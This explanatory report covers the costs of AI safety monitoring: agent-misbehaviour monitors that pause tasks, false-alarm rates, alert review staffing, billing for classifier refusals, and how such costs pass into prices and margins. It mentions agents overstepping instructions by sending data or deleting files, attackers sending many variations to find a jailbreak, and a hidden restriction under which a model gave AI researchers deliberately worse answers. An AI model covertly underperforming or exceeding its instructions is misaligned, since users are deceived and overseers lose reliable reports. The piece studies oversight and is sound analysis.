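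Vetting lets honest specialists do most of the work that the standard safeguards would otherwise block, but it takes extra effort. Organisations have to apply, individuals have to prove their identity, and members who want to use Daybreak Blue must turn on stricter account security. OpenAI is also expanding access in phases, so some defenders have to wait.

### When monitoring stops an agent halfway

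OpenAI's monitoring of Astra for misbehaviour can also interrupt customers. If the monitor finds signs that an agent has seriously overstepped its instructions, for example by sending sensitive data or deleting files the user wanted to keep, it can pause or end the conversation. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for developers, stresses that a flag doesn't prove that the agent or the user did anything wrong.

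Users of ChatGPT and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can often read the monitor's findings, compare them with what they wanted, and let the task continue. But in the API, the customer's program receives an error and the conversation can't resume. The guide tells developers to stop further actions, keep the records and have a person compare the agent's work with the task. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so some actions may already have gone through, and stopping the task doesn't reverse them.

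Suppose the insurer's agent is working through 400 claims and the monitor stops it after 250, while it is moving medical records to an outside assessor. An employee has to find out which letters went out, which payments the agent approved and whether the transfer was correct, then set up a new task for the remaining claims. The employee may not learn what triggered the alarm. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* says the company can't give a detailed explanation when a request uses zero data retention. By contrast, OpenAI said in July 2026 that its own staff could continue a session after a false alarm from an internal predecessor of the monitor.

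Before the launch, OpenAI warned that the system "may occasionally" flag legitimate activity, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It said it would keep adjusting the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions. That warning, the help page and the developers' guide do not give a rate for these mistaken flags. The system card calls the monitor's thresholds conservative and warns that the monitor may still miss misbehaviour, which suggests that OpenAI prefers too many flags to too few.

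Even a very low false-alarm rate could matter for long tasks. If each request to a model has a 0.05 percent chance of a false alarm, the rate Cunningham and colleagues reported for chat, an agent that makes 100 requests has about a 5 percent chance of triggering at least one (1 − 0.9995^100). For 1,000 requests, the chance is about 39 percent. These figures assume that requests are independent, but false alarms cluster on certain subjects, so the insurer's agent would probably trigger fewer and a toxicology laboratory's agent more. Each false alarm also wastes more work in a long task.

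Wrongful stops can cost the customer as much as monitoring costs the provider. Suppose a task costs the provider $2.25 to serve and monitoring adds 20 percent, or 45 cents. If an employee paid $60 an hour needs 45 minutes to sort out a stopped task, each wrongful stop costs the customer $45. At one wrongful stop per 100 tasks, that averages 45 cents a task, the same as the cost of monitoring.

Customers can avoid these stops by building their software differently. OpenAI can stop an API conversation only if it can link one request to the next. Some ways of using its newer interface, the Responses API, don't provide that link, so OpenAI can alert the customer but can't end the task automatically. This monitoring doesn't cover an older interface, Chat Completions, because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time there. If a business avoids automatic stops and doesn't act on the alerts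 quickly enough itself, it loses a safeguard against an agent that really is deleting the wrong files.

### How long customers wait

In a monitoring cascade, most mistakes by the first check cause a delay rather than a refusal. If Astra's activation probes detect signs of harmful content, the system pauses the answer while another check examines it, then resumes if the answer is harmless. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that this can make a response take longer than usual, but doesn't specify how much longer.

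Suppose the first check flags 5.5 percent of the million requests in the earlier example, the share flagged in Anthropic's December 2025 trial, and the second check takes two seconds. Customers wait an extra 31 hours in total. At $60 an hour, that time is worth about $1,800, more than the $1,250 the provider spends on computing. The comparison probably exaggerates the loss, because two seconds hardly matter to someone reading a long reply. The delay matters more in a phone conversation with an AI agent, or when a program makes hundreds of requests one after another.

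OpenAI avoids this delay in its misbehaviour monitoring by letting the agent continue while the monitor runs. Waiting two seconds for approval at each of 100 steps would add more than three minutes to a task. The customer gets faster service but accepts that a harmful action may finish before the monitor reacts. OpenAI advises businesses to keep human approval for consequential actions, which brings back some of the delay and adds staff time.

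### Who reviews the alerts

Even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts when very few customers intend harm. Suppose ten of the million requests are dangerous, and the monitor flags all ten along with 5,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 500 is correct. If staff spent ten minutes on each flag at $60 an hour, review would cost about $50,000, as much as the provider's revenue from the million requests.

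Developers therefore let software clear most flags before a person sees them. OpenAI runs a deeper automated review of accounts that cross its risk thresholds, followed by manual review "in certain cases". According to Blockchain News's summary of a March 2026 OpenAI post, the company monitored its internal coding agents for five months, covering tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 alerts needed human review, or at most one for every 20,000 sessions, and many of those came from deliberate tests.

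At that rate, the staff would see about seven alerts a day. Answering them quickly may cost more than one would expect for so few alerts. Under the rules that OpenAI announced in August 2026 for its internal work, the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so somebody has to be available at night and at weekends. OpenAI's post doesn't give the size of these teams or their pay, and the Astra system card doesn't give staffing figures for manual review either.

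As a rough illustration, keeping one trained person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes about five full-time employees, allowing for holidays and illness. At an assumed $250,000 a year each, including benefits and other employment costs, they cost $1.25 million a year. A developer with a hundredth of the alerts would get one about every two weeks, but would need the same five people to answer it within half an hour. Part of the cost of investigation is therefore fixed. A company can reduce it by putting staff with other duties on call, as OpenAI seems to do with its researchers, though that is harder with only a handful of engineers.

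Customers do some of the reviewing too. If OpenAI repeatedly blocks a harmless request, it asks the customer to send OpenAI's support staff the exact message, the time, the model used and a description of the task with confidential details removed. For a single wrong block, the customer can sometimes click a thumbs-down button, which helps OpenAI improve its systems but doesn't get the customer an answer.

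Wrongly restricting an account can do far more harm than wrongly blocking one request. OpenAI may restrict an account's access to certain capabilities, or suspend it, and acknowledges that this is "a coarse tool" in fields where the same work can help or harm. If the account belongs to a company whose application serves thousands of people, one person's behaviour could affect the service for all of them. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier for the end user to each request so that it can act against that person alone, but the customer company has to build this into its software before a problem occurs.

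## How does monitoring appear on the customer's bill?

Monitoring often isn't listed separately on the bill. Anthropic includes its classifiers in the price of its models, and OpenAI gives away a tool that checks text for harmful content. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell filters through their cloud businesses and charge by the amount of text checked. Blocked answers can also change the bill, and Anthropic changed its rules for billing them twice in 2026.

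### Included, free or metered

An Opus 5.5 customer pays $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, whether the question is about insurance or anthrax. Ordinary customers can't save money by switching the classifiers off. Suppose a business sends a million requests, each with a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer. It pays $4,000 for the prompts and $10,000 for the answers. If classifiers account for 5 percent of serving costs, as Amodei said they do for some models, and Anthropic keeps a 44 percent margin, about $390 of the $14,000 pays for monitoring.

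OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free tool that scores text and images for categories such as harassment, self-harm and violence. According to OpenAI's *Is the Moderation endpoint free to use?*, checks don't count towards a customer's monthly usage limits either. A business can check a prompt before sending it to a model, or ask for the scores along with the answer. In the second case, the model writes its answer whatever the scores, and the business decides what to block, so it also pays for the answers it blocks. CloudZero, a seller of cost-tracking software, lists GPT-6 Astra's launch price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At that price, each blocked answer costs 3.5 cents. If the business shows answers as the model writes them, the scores arrive only after the user has seen the whole text.

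Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rents out models from many developers through its Bedrock service and sells filters for them, called Guardrails. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price page lists content filters at $0.15 per 1,000 text units. A text unit is up to 1,000 characters, and AWS rounds up. At about four characters per token, each request in the example uses four units for the prompt and two for the answer, so content filters cost $900 for the million requests. Blocking topics the business has ruled out costs another $900, and detecting personal information costs $600. Simple word filters are free.

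Rounding up makes short messages relatively expensive. In one AWS example, a chatbot receives a 200-character question and gives a 1,500-character answer. The customer pays for three units, enough to check 3,000 characters.

Microsoft uses almost the same unit for Azure AI Content Safety but calls it a text record. The current price is harder to establish because Microsoft refers customers to a calculator. In a help forum thread, *Why are Content Safety input tokens so expensive?* (Dziaugys, 2025), a volunteer moderator gave the price as $0.38 per 1,000 records. If that price is still current, the example costs $2,280.

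Under Google Cloud's *Model Armor* price list, the first 2 million tokens each month are free and each further million costs $0.10. Model Armor checks for harmful content, leaks of sensitive data and prompt injection, which means hidden instructions meant to hijack a model. It also works with other companies' models.

| Monitoring | Unit price | Cost for a million requests | Compared with Opus 5.5's $14,000 |
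|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's own classifiers | Included | No separate charge | – |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Free | $0 | – |
| Google Model Armor | $0.10 per million tokens | $150 | 1% |
| AWS content filters | $0.15 per 1,000 units | $900 | 6% |
| AWS content, topic and personal-information filters | $0.40 per 1,000 units | $2,400 | 17% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | About $0.38 per 1,000 records | About $2,280 | 16% |

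These prices cover different kinds of protection. The cloud filters mostly guard against what would embarrass or expose the business itself, such as an abusive chatbot or a leaked customer record. Claude's classifiers are meant largely to protect people outside the contract from weapons and cyberattacks. A business that buys Claude through Bedrock and adds Guardrails pays for both.

Metered prices have fallen substantially. Microsoft's product launched at $0.75 per 1,000 records, according to Zarfati (2023), in *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety*. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (AWS, 2024) announced an 80 percent cut in the price of content filters, to today's $0.15, so AWS must have charged the same $0.75 until December 2024. At that price, filtering the million requests would have cost $4,500.

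### When a classifier refuses or cuts off an answer

In 2025, Anthropic charged for the output a model had produced before a classifier stopped it. In early June 2026, according to its *Claude Platform* notes, it stopped charging for API requests that the model refused before producing any output. Under the June version of *Refusals and fallback*, an Anthropic guide for developers, these refusals also didn't count towards a customer's rate limits, which cap how much the customer can send in a given time.

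The exemption lasted less than four months for some subjects. On September 24, Anthropic resumed charging for refusals that come before any output if they concern biology, the development of competing AI models, or attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. Refusals over cybersecurity or other harms remain free if they come before any output. All refusals count towards rate limits again, so a customer near its limit can lose capacity to requests that produced nothing.

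The current version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says the company charges for refusals in some categories to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Someone looking for a jailbreak may send thousands of variations of a forbidden question, and free refusals would make that search cheaper. Anthropic chose these categories because it measures few false alarms in them, and it may change the list as it takes new measurements.

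The charge for refused requests is probably too small to stop a determined attacker. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's newest classifiers. If each attempt had used 1,000 input tokens on Claude Fable 5.2, at $8 per million, and every one had been refused, they would have paid about $1,600. Longer prompts would cost more, and if attackers used stolen credentials, somebody else would pay.

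Even if false alarms are rare overall, biologists can still get many of them, because Fable often diverts their professional questions. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers also read files, web search results and other material that the customer didn't write. A customer could therefore pay for a refusal that a web page caused.

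If a classifier stops an answer partway through, Anthropic charges for the prompt and the output so far, whatever the subject. The company tells developers to treat the partial answer as incomplete and to discard it if they don't switch to another model.

Other providers' rules are less complete. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* limits charges to requests that return code 200, the web's code for success. Customers may still be charged for a safety refusal, because a service can report a refusal as a success, as Anthropic's does. CloudZero's guide to Astra's prices gives no billing rule for work done before OpenAI's monitoring stops a task. If OpenAI charges for that work, a customer whose task is stopped after reading 200,000 tokens and writing 20,000 would pay $3 at Astra's launch price, and may have to pay much of that again.

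### Paying for two models to get one answer

Customers who want an answer after a refusal can send the request to another Claude model. Anthropic's consumer apps do this by default, while API customers have to set it up. For biology questions refused by Fable 5.2, the replacement is currently Opus 5, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. With 1,000 tokens in and 500 out, and a cut-off after 250 output tokens where there is one, the charges are:

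| What happens to a biology request | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable answers in full | 2.80 cents | – | 2.80 cents |
| The customer asks Opus directly | – | 1.75 cents | 1.75 cents |
| Fable refuses before any output | 0.80 cents | – | 0.80 cents |
| Fable refuses before any output, then Opus answers | 0.80 cents | 1.75 cents | 2.55 cents |
| A classifier cuts Fable off, then Opus starts again | 1.80 cents | 1.75 cents | 3.55 cents |

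When monitoring stops Fable partway through an answer and Opus starts over, the customer can pay 27 percent more than for a complete answer from Fable, the better model. If the customer receives text as the model writes it, Opus continues from Fable's partial answer instead, and the total is about 3 cents. If Fable refuses on cybersecurity grounds before writing anything, the customer pays only for Opus's answer.

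Without a separate credit, switching models during a long conversation would cost much more. Caching makes repeated text cheaper, but each model needs its own cache. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) lists the price of storing text as 1.25 or 2 times the normal input price, and the price of reusing it as a tenth of the normal input price. Moving a 100,000-token conversation to Opus 5 would ordinarily cost at least 62.5 cents. With the credit, Anthropic charges 5 cents, as if Opus had already stored the text.

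According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, developers who write their own retry must use the credit within five minutes, and the credit doesn't cover batch requests or refusals by the small Haiku 5.5 model. Anthropic also remembers for about an hour which model took over a conversation. If the customer has set up automatic switching in the API, later requests usually go straight to that model, and the customer doesn't pay for Fable to refuse them again.

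### Fable's hidden limits

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, it had a hidden restriction on AI development work, so customers could pay full price for a deliberately worse answer. They couldn't tell when this happened, so they couldn't choose a cheaper model or ask for a refund.

Willison (2026) writes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that the policy caused a "huge outcry". Anthropic first defended the restriction as a way to avoid helping the actors most willing to break its terms. It then told Fortune that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and promised to make the safeguard visible. It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusal altogether.

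A customer who triggers the restriction now gets a refusal that names the category, or an answer labelled with the model that wrote it. This solves the problem of secrecy, but the customer can still pay for a false alarm. AI development is one of the categories for which Anthropic resumed charging in September, so if Fable refuses a programmer's harmless request, the programmer pays 0.8 cents for the refusal and 1.75 cents for the answer from Opus.

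### xAI's five-cent fee

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, still charges a fee for breaking its usage rules. xAI's *Pricing*, last updated on October 10, 2026, sets it at $0.05 for each request that xAI's system catches before generating an answer in its Responses API. If the system catches the violation later, xAI charges the normal price of the generation instead.

On Grok 4.7, which costs $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, a request with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs half a cent. The fee is five cents, ten times as much. Catching a violation in such a request early saves xAI the work of generating an answer, but the customer pays more than if it were caught late. For prompts over 25,000 tokens, the customer pays less when the violation is caught early, because the input alone costs more than the fee.

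For most businesses, the fee would be a small part of the bill. Anthropic's newest classifiers refused 0.05 percent of live chat traffic. If xAI's filter wrongly caught the same share of the million requests, the business would pay $25 in fees on top of about $5,000 for its answers. But if a toxicology laboratory sent 10,000 requests and the filter caught half of them, the laboratory would pay $250 in fees and only $25 for the 5,000 answers it received. xAI's price page doesn't mention refunds for mistakes.

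### What each way of charging encourages

When monitoring is metered separately, a business can see what it costs, compare suppliers and choose filters that suit the application. AWS lets a customer set up several guardrails, for example a strict one for a public chatbot and a lighter one for an internal tool. The business can also save money by checking less. Leaving the answers unchecked would cut AWS's $900 charge to $600, but the filters would then miss harmful answers to innocent-looking prompts.

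Businesses are most tempted to switch off content filters when the model is cheap. AWS charges $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens for Google's Gemma 4 31B. At those prices, the million requests cost $340, and the content filters cost $900. Switching the filters off reduces the combined bill by 73 percent, compared with 6 percent for a business using Opus 5.5. A business would probably keep the filters that protect its own reputation, but it has less reason to pay for checks that protect strangers.

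Prepaid allowances reduce the incentive to switch the filter off, because doing so saves no money until the allowance is used up. Some subscriptions to Google's Security Command Center include 3 billion Model Armor tokens a month, enough to check the million requests twice.

With a bundled price, the provider can monitor every customer, including those who would never buy a filter. Careful customers then help pay for checking riskier ones. Suppose 95 percent of requests need only a light check costing 0.01 cents, and the other 5 percent need closer checks costing 0.5 cents. The average cost is 0.0345 cents, so the ordinary customer overpays by about 0.025 cents, or less than 2 percent of the price of an Opus 5.5 request. Many of the customers who benefit from this modest subsidy are biologists and security staff doing legitimate work.

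Bundling also lets the provider keep whatever it saves on monitoring. It can save by building a better probe or by accepting a cruder filter, and the customer sees the same price either way. (Whether providers raise their token prices when monitoring costs rise is a separate question.)

The rules for refusals affect how much a provider loses from its own false alarms. Assume that Anthropic earns a 44 percent margin on both models, and that refusing a request uses as much computing as reading it normally would. Fable's full answer to the biology question then earns Anthropic 1.23 cents. If Fable wrongly refuses and Opus answers, Anthropic earns 0.32 cents when the refusal is free and 1.12 cents when it charges for it. Anthropic therefore loses 0.91 cents on the false alarm if the refusal is free, but only 0.11 cents if it charges. Charging removes most of its immediate financial reason to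 prevent such mistakes, although it still has reason to worry about customers leaving. Anthropic reduces the harm to customers by charging only in categories where it has measured few false alarms, but customers have to rely on its unpublished measurements.

A violation fee charges the cost of monitoring to the customers who trigger the filter, so careful users don't subsidise careless ones. It could also discourage people from testing the limits of the safeguards. But xAI collects ten times as much for a short request that its filter wrongly flags as for one it answers, so it has little immediate reason to make the filter more precise. The fee also gives honest researchers more reason to avoid subjects that might trigger the filter, or to use a provider that doesn't charge for refusals.

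The fee also falls on whoever holds the account. A business whose chatbot serves thousands of people pays for its users' violations unless it can trace them and pass the charge on. Since October 20, Anthropic, like OpenAI, has let businesses identify the end customer behind each API request. A business that does this could work out whose requests led to refusal charges.

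## Is the cost passed on in prices or taken from margins?

A customer whose bill has no line for monitoring may still pay for it through the token price. One of the oldest results in the economics of taxation is that buyers and sellers end up in the same position whichever of them hands over the tax, because the price rises if the seller pays it and the pre-tax price falls if the buyer does. Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, extend this result to markets where sellers have some power over the price. For AI services, it implies that a bundled charge and a separate one should cost customers about the same, provided they can't avoid the separate charge by switching the monitoring off. The amount they pay depends mostly on how many developers bear the cost and how easily customers can move between them.

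### A seller without rivals

In a market with many small sellers, pass-through depends on which side can adjust more easily:

pass-through = 1 / (1 + elasticity of demand / elasticity of supply)

Each elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity changes when the price changes by 1 percent. If buyers and sellers are equally responsive to price, buyers pay half of any new cost. If sellers can expand output at the same cost per unit, the elasticity of supply is very large and buyers pay nearly all of the new cost.

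A monopolist chooses its price, so the calculation is different. Suppose each request costs a developer c to serve, and demand is linear, which means that every extra cent on the price loses the same number of requests. At some price a, nobody buys. The developer earns P − c on each request and the number of requests is proportional to a − P, so its profit is proportional to:

(P − c) × (a − P)

If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a developer's profit is largest when its price is halfway between its cost per unit and the price at which nobody would buy. If monitoring raises the cost per unit by one cent, that halfway point rises by half a cent, so the developer passes on 50 percent of the increase.

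The developer loses more than the half it doesn't pass on, because the higher price also reduces its sales. Weyl and Fabinger show that a small cost increase reduces a monopolist's profit by the full amount of the increase, and that customers pay their share in addition. With linear demand, $1 million of extra monitoring costs would leave the developer about $1 million worse off and its customers about $500,000 worse off.

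### Several sellers of the same thing

A model named after the French economist Cournot covers markets with a few sellers. Each of n companies sells the same product and decides how much to sell, taking the others' sales as given. The price then settles at the level where customers buy the whole amount. With linear demand and constant costs, that price is:

P = (a + c1 + c2 + … + cn) / (n + 1)

Under this formula, if costs rise by one cent at all n companies, the price rises by n/(n + 1) of a cent. If only one company's cost rises by a cent, the price rises by 1/(n + 1) of a cent. According to Oxera's *Cartel damages claims* (2018), which cites a 2005 analysis by ten Kate and Niels, the second increase is the same regardless of that company's market share.

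| Number of sellers | Passed on if all bear the cost | Passed on if one bears it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | 83% | 17% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% |

Competition therefore makes a cost easier to recover when competitors share it and harder when only one company bears it. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for the UK's competition authority, points out that a company in a perfectly competitive market can't pass on a cost that only it bears.

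If k of the n sellers bear the monitoring cost, the price rises by k/(n + 1) of that cost. If three laboratories monitor their models and compete with two companies that host open-weight models without monitoring, the laboratories recover 3/6, or 50 percent, of the cost through higher prices. They would recover 75 percent if they were the only sellers.

### Why monitoring alone is expensive

Suppose three identical developers compete to provide the insurer's claim summary at a price of 3.2 cents, and serving it costs each of them 1.6 cents. (These figures imply that nobody would buy at 8 cents.) Monitoring adds 20 percent, or 0.32 cents, to the serving cost. In the last two columns, only one developer monitors.

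| | No monitoring | All three monitor | The only one that monitors | Each of its two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 3.20 cents | 3.44 cents | 3.28 cents | 3.28 cents |
| Cost per request | 1.60 cents | 1.92 cents | 1.92 cents | 1.60 cents |
| Earned per request | 1.60 cents | 1.52 cents | 1.36 cents | 1.68 cents |
| Requests sold | 100 | 95 | 85 | 105 |
| Profit (before = 100) | 100 | 90 | 72 | 110 |

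The developer that monitors alone sells 15 fewer requests, but its rivals sell 10 more combined. Total sales fall only from 300 to 295, so the price rises only slightly. The developer recovers a quarter of its monitoring cost per request and loses 28 percent of its profit, while each rival's profit rises by 10 percent. If all three monitor, each loses about 10 percent of its profit. With an overhead of 5 percent, a developer would lose 7 percent of its profit if it monitored alone and 2.5 percent if all three did.

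The model assumes that customers place no value on the monitoring itself, but it explains why a company might refuse to adopt a safeguard alone yet accept a rule requiring every company to adopt it.

Evidence from other industries supports the direction of these results better than their size. RBB Economics found some support for the prediction that companies pass on shared costs more fully than costs that only they face, but no clear evidence of how large the difference is. Using 30 years of data, Miller, Osborne and Sheu (2017) found in *Pass-through in a concentrated industry* that American cement makers passed on more than 100 percent of changes in fuel costs, although only a few companies compete in that industry. The formula for three sellers predicts 75 percent.

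### The shape of demand

Pass-through can exceed 100 percent when demand isn't linear. Suppose a monopolist always loses about 2 percent of its sales when it raises its price by 1 percent, however high the price already is. Its most profitable price is then always twice its cost. A developer with a serving cost of 1.6 cents charges 3.2 cents, as in the example above, but adding 0.32 cents of monitoring raises its price by 0.64 cents. With linear demand and the same starting price, the increase would be only 0.16 cents. The developer can pass on more than the full cost because each extra cent drives away fewer customers as the price rises, and those who remain are the ones who need the service most.

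Predicting the price increase requires knowing how demand changes as the price moves away from its present level. RBB Economics found few studies that had measured this in any industry. AI customers seem to have become more sensitive to price. In Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive says that cost, which had never come up before, is now the second most common issue customers raise.

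### Products that differ

Because AI models differ, a company that has built its software around Claude would need to test and adjust that software before switching to GPT, so the company may accept a small price difference. But Sacra notes that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI, and move work between them as new releases change which model is best at a task.

Suppose two developers set their own prices, and half of the requests that one loses by charging more go to the other. If only the first has to pay for monitoring, it raises its price by 53 percent of the added cost, and its rival raises its own price by 13 percent of that cost. With the same 20 percent overhead and the same starting margin, the first developer's profit falls by about 18 percent. In the Cournot model, where the two sell identical products, it could recover only 33 percent of the added cost through a higher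 price, and its profit would fall by about 25 percent.

The 25 percent in the three-seller example may therefore be too low for a developer with a distinctive model. It is probably more accurate for the cheaper models that many companies offer for routine work such as sorting email. A monitor also adds the largest percentage to the cost of serving these cheaper models.

### When computing capacity is scarce

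The formulas also assume that a developer can always serve another request at the same cost, but it may have no chips to spare. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* links the company's revenue directly to its available computing, and Axios describes the shortage of computing as a limit on AI laboratories' revenue growth.

If a developer's computing capacity is fixed, monitoring raises prices only when it uses some of that capacity. Paying more staff to review alerts doesn't change how many requests the developer can answer, so it still charges the highest price that will fill its capacity, and the staff costs come entirely out of its profit. A classifier that adds 20 percent to the computing for each request cuts the number of requests the same chips can handle by a sixth, and the smaller supply raises the price.

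If all developers add such a classifier, and a 1 percent price increase reduces demand by about 1 percent, the price rises by 20 percent. Revenue stays the same, so customers bear the whole cost by paying more or going without. If demand is twice as sensitive, the price rises by only 9.5 percent and revenue falls by 9 percent. A developer that has a third of the industry's capacity and adds the classifier alone does worse. At the lower sensitivity, the market price rises by about 6 percent, but the developer has a sixth less to sell, so its revenue falls by 12 percent. Its rivals' revenue rises by 6 percent.

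Anthropic was between these extremes in the third quarter of 2026, because it could get more computing at short notice, but at a higher price. Pass-through is lower when each additional unit costs more than the last, because when a price rise drives some customers away, the company can give up its most expensive capacity. *Does competition increase pass-through?*, a paper from Cambridge's economics faculty, finds that even modestly rising costs can reverse the usual effect of competition, so that more intense competition lowers pass-through, provided pass-through starts below 100 percent.

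If demand slumped, developers would have little extra cost to pass on, because they could run monitoring on idle chips almost for free. They would also be more likely to cut prices to fill their capacity. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that Anthropic's fixed commitments could squeeze its margins if demand slows, since its customers can leave at any time.

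### Subscriptions and services sold at a loss

Flat-fee subscriptions brought in 21 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, and usage charges brought in the rest. A developer can pass monitoring costs on to subscribers without changing the fee by lowering their usage allowance. If monitoring makes each request 5 percent more expensive to serve, cutting the allowance by a little under 5 percent offsets the increase for subscribers who use all of it, and those who rarely reach the limit wouldn't notice the cut.

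Users of a free chatbot pay nothing, so the developer has to cover the cost of monitoring them from advertising, paying customers or investors. Free users may also make companies' margins harder to compare. Bergen (2025), citing The Information, wrote that OpenAI had better margins on paid accounts than Anthropic after computing costs, while Anthropic spent more efficiently on servers overall.

The formulas are of little use for a service that a company deliberately sells below cost. They assume that the company has already chosen the price that earns the most today, but a company trying to win users charges less. It may absorb a new cost for years and recover it once it has many customers, or it may never recover it. Investors will not fund these losses indefinitely, though. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Elon Musk describing the cost of serving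 Grok Bot, his company's always-on agent, as "unsustainably high relative to revenue". A company in that position has to raise its prices, restrict use or find cheaper ways to serve and monitor the agent.

### Fixed costs and the insurer's customers

Red-teaming and policy work cost the same however many requests arrive, so they don't appear in the price formulas. Oxera's *If you don’t know, you can pass* similarly observes that companies are more likely to pass on variable costs than fixed ones. Fixed costs can still raise prices by driving a company out of the market. If one of the three developers in the insurer example quit because it couldn't afford its safety staff, the price would rise from 3.2 cents to 3.73. The customer would pay 17 percent more, and the increase would go to the two remaining developers as profit.

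Pass-through happens again when the insurer sets its premiums, and RBB Economics explains that the two rates multiply. If all three developers monitor and pass on 75 percent of the cost, and the insurer passes on half of its own increase, policyholders pay 37.5 percent of the original monitoring cost. The insurer bears another 37.5 percent, and the developers bear the remaining 25 percent through lower income per request. For one claim summary, the policyholders' share is 0.12 cents. A company that mainly resells AI, such as the maker of a coding assistant, has much more reason than the insurer to raise its prices, because model fees are a large part of its costs.

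### What an overhead does to the margin

If the price doesn't change, the effect on gross margin is simple to calculate:

points of margin lost = serving cost as a percentage of revenue × overhead

If serving the model takes half of revenue and the developer absorbs the full cost of monitoring, a 5 percent overhead on serving costs lowers gross margin by 2.5 percentage points, and a 20 percent overhead lowers it by 10 points. The 0.8 percent overhead estimated for Anthropic's newest chat classifiers would lower it by 0.4 points. The table starts from a gross margin of 50 percent and adds the effect of passing some of the cost on in prices.

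| Share of the cost passed on | Margin with a 5% overhead | Margin with a 20% overhead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 40.0% |
| 25%, as when one of three monitors | 47.8% | 41.5% |
| 75%, as when all three monitor | 48.5% | 44.2% |
| 100% | 48.8% | 45.5% |

A developer's percentage margin falls even when customers pay the whole cost of monitoring. Its profit per request stays the same but becomes a smaller share of a higher price. To keep a 50 percent margin, the developer would have to raise its price by twice the monitoring cost. Managers who promise investors a certain margin may therefore resist monitoring even when customers are willing to cover the full cost.

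Monitoring that adds a given percentage to inference spending reduces margins more for a company that spends more of its revenue on inference. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* estimates that OpenAI spent about $4 billion of its roughly $6 billion in revenue on inference computing between August and December 2025. At that ratio, absorbing a 5 percent increase in inference spending would lower its margin by 3.3 percentage points, and absorbing a 20 percent increase would lower it by 13.3 points.

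Investors have reason to care about differences of this size. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) calculated that Anthropic needed gross margins of 40 to 50 percent, along with enormous growth, to justify its $965 billion valuation. PitchBook estimated the margin at 44 percent. If prices didn't change, a further 20 percent overhead on all traffic would cut it to about 33 percent, while a further overhead of only 5 percent would leave it at about 41 percent, just inside the range.

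### OpenAI's answer in August

OpenAI has made one direct public statement about who would pay for a particular monitoring system. According to The Next Web, a spokesperson told The Register, a technology news site, that customers would not be charged for the extended monitoring's 20 percent overhead, because it reflected internal research.

Theory predicts that developers will take the cost of monitoring training runs from their margins, at least in the short run. This monitoring doesn't make it more expensive to answer a customer's next request, so raising the price of that request would only lose sales. The same is true of the other work OpenAI described in August, such as isolating its research systems from the internet and moving paused experiments into more secure environments. OpenAI said this had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

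It is therefore much easier for a developer to promise not to pass on the cost of monitoring its research than the cost of monitoring its customers. The promise is also hard to check. OpenAI can keep it by adding no surcharge and still price its next model higher than it would have without the monitoring, because nobody outside the company knows what the lower price would have been. If research and customers use the same scarce chips, monitoring the research also leaves less capacity to sell, which can raise prices even if nobody decides to pass on the cost.

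eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* argues that the overhead will inevitably squeeze margins. It would reduce OpenAI's operating margin, which takes research spending into account, but not its gross margin, which leaves research out. eWeek also describes the overhead as a fifth of a computing cluster, but an addition of 20 percent is at most a sixth of the total.

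For now, the research cost probably falls on OpenAI's investors. The Next Web reports that the company doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030, and that absorbing the bill adds to its burden as it prepares to sell shares to the public.

The spokesperson's reason no longer covered all of the monitoring once Astra went on sale on September 3, because OpenAI then began monitoring the model's tool use for customers as well. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that the company had already announced additional monitoring of the new model's written reasoning. The cost of this monitoring does grow with each customer's use, so the August statement is little help in determining who pays it.

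### Astra and Fable at the same price

Astra's launch price offers some evidence, because it included no visible premium over OpenAI's closest rival. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same as Anthropic charged for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). The insurer's request cost 8 cents on any of the three models. If serving it cost half of that and monitoring added 20 percent to the serving cost, OpenAI would have had to charge 8.8 cents to pass on the full cost of monitoring, or $11 per million input tokens and $55 per million output tokens.

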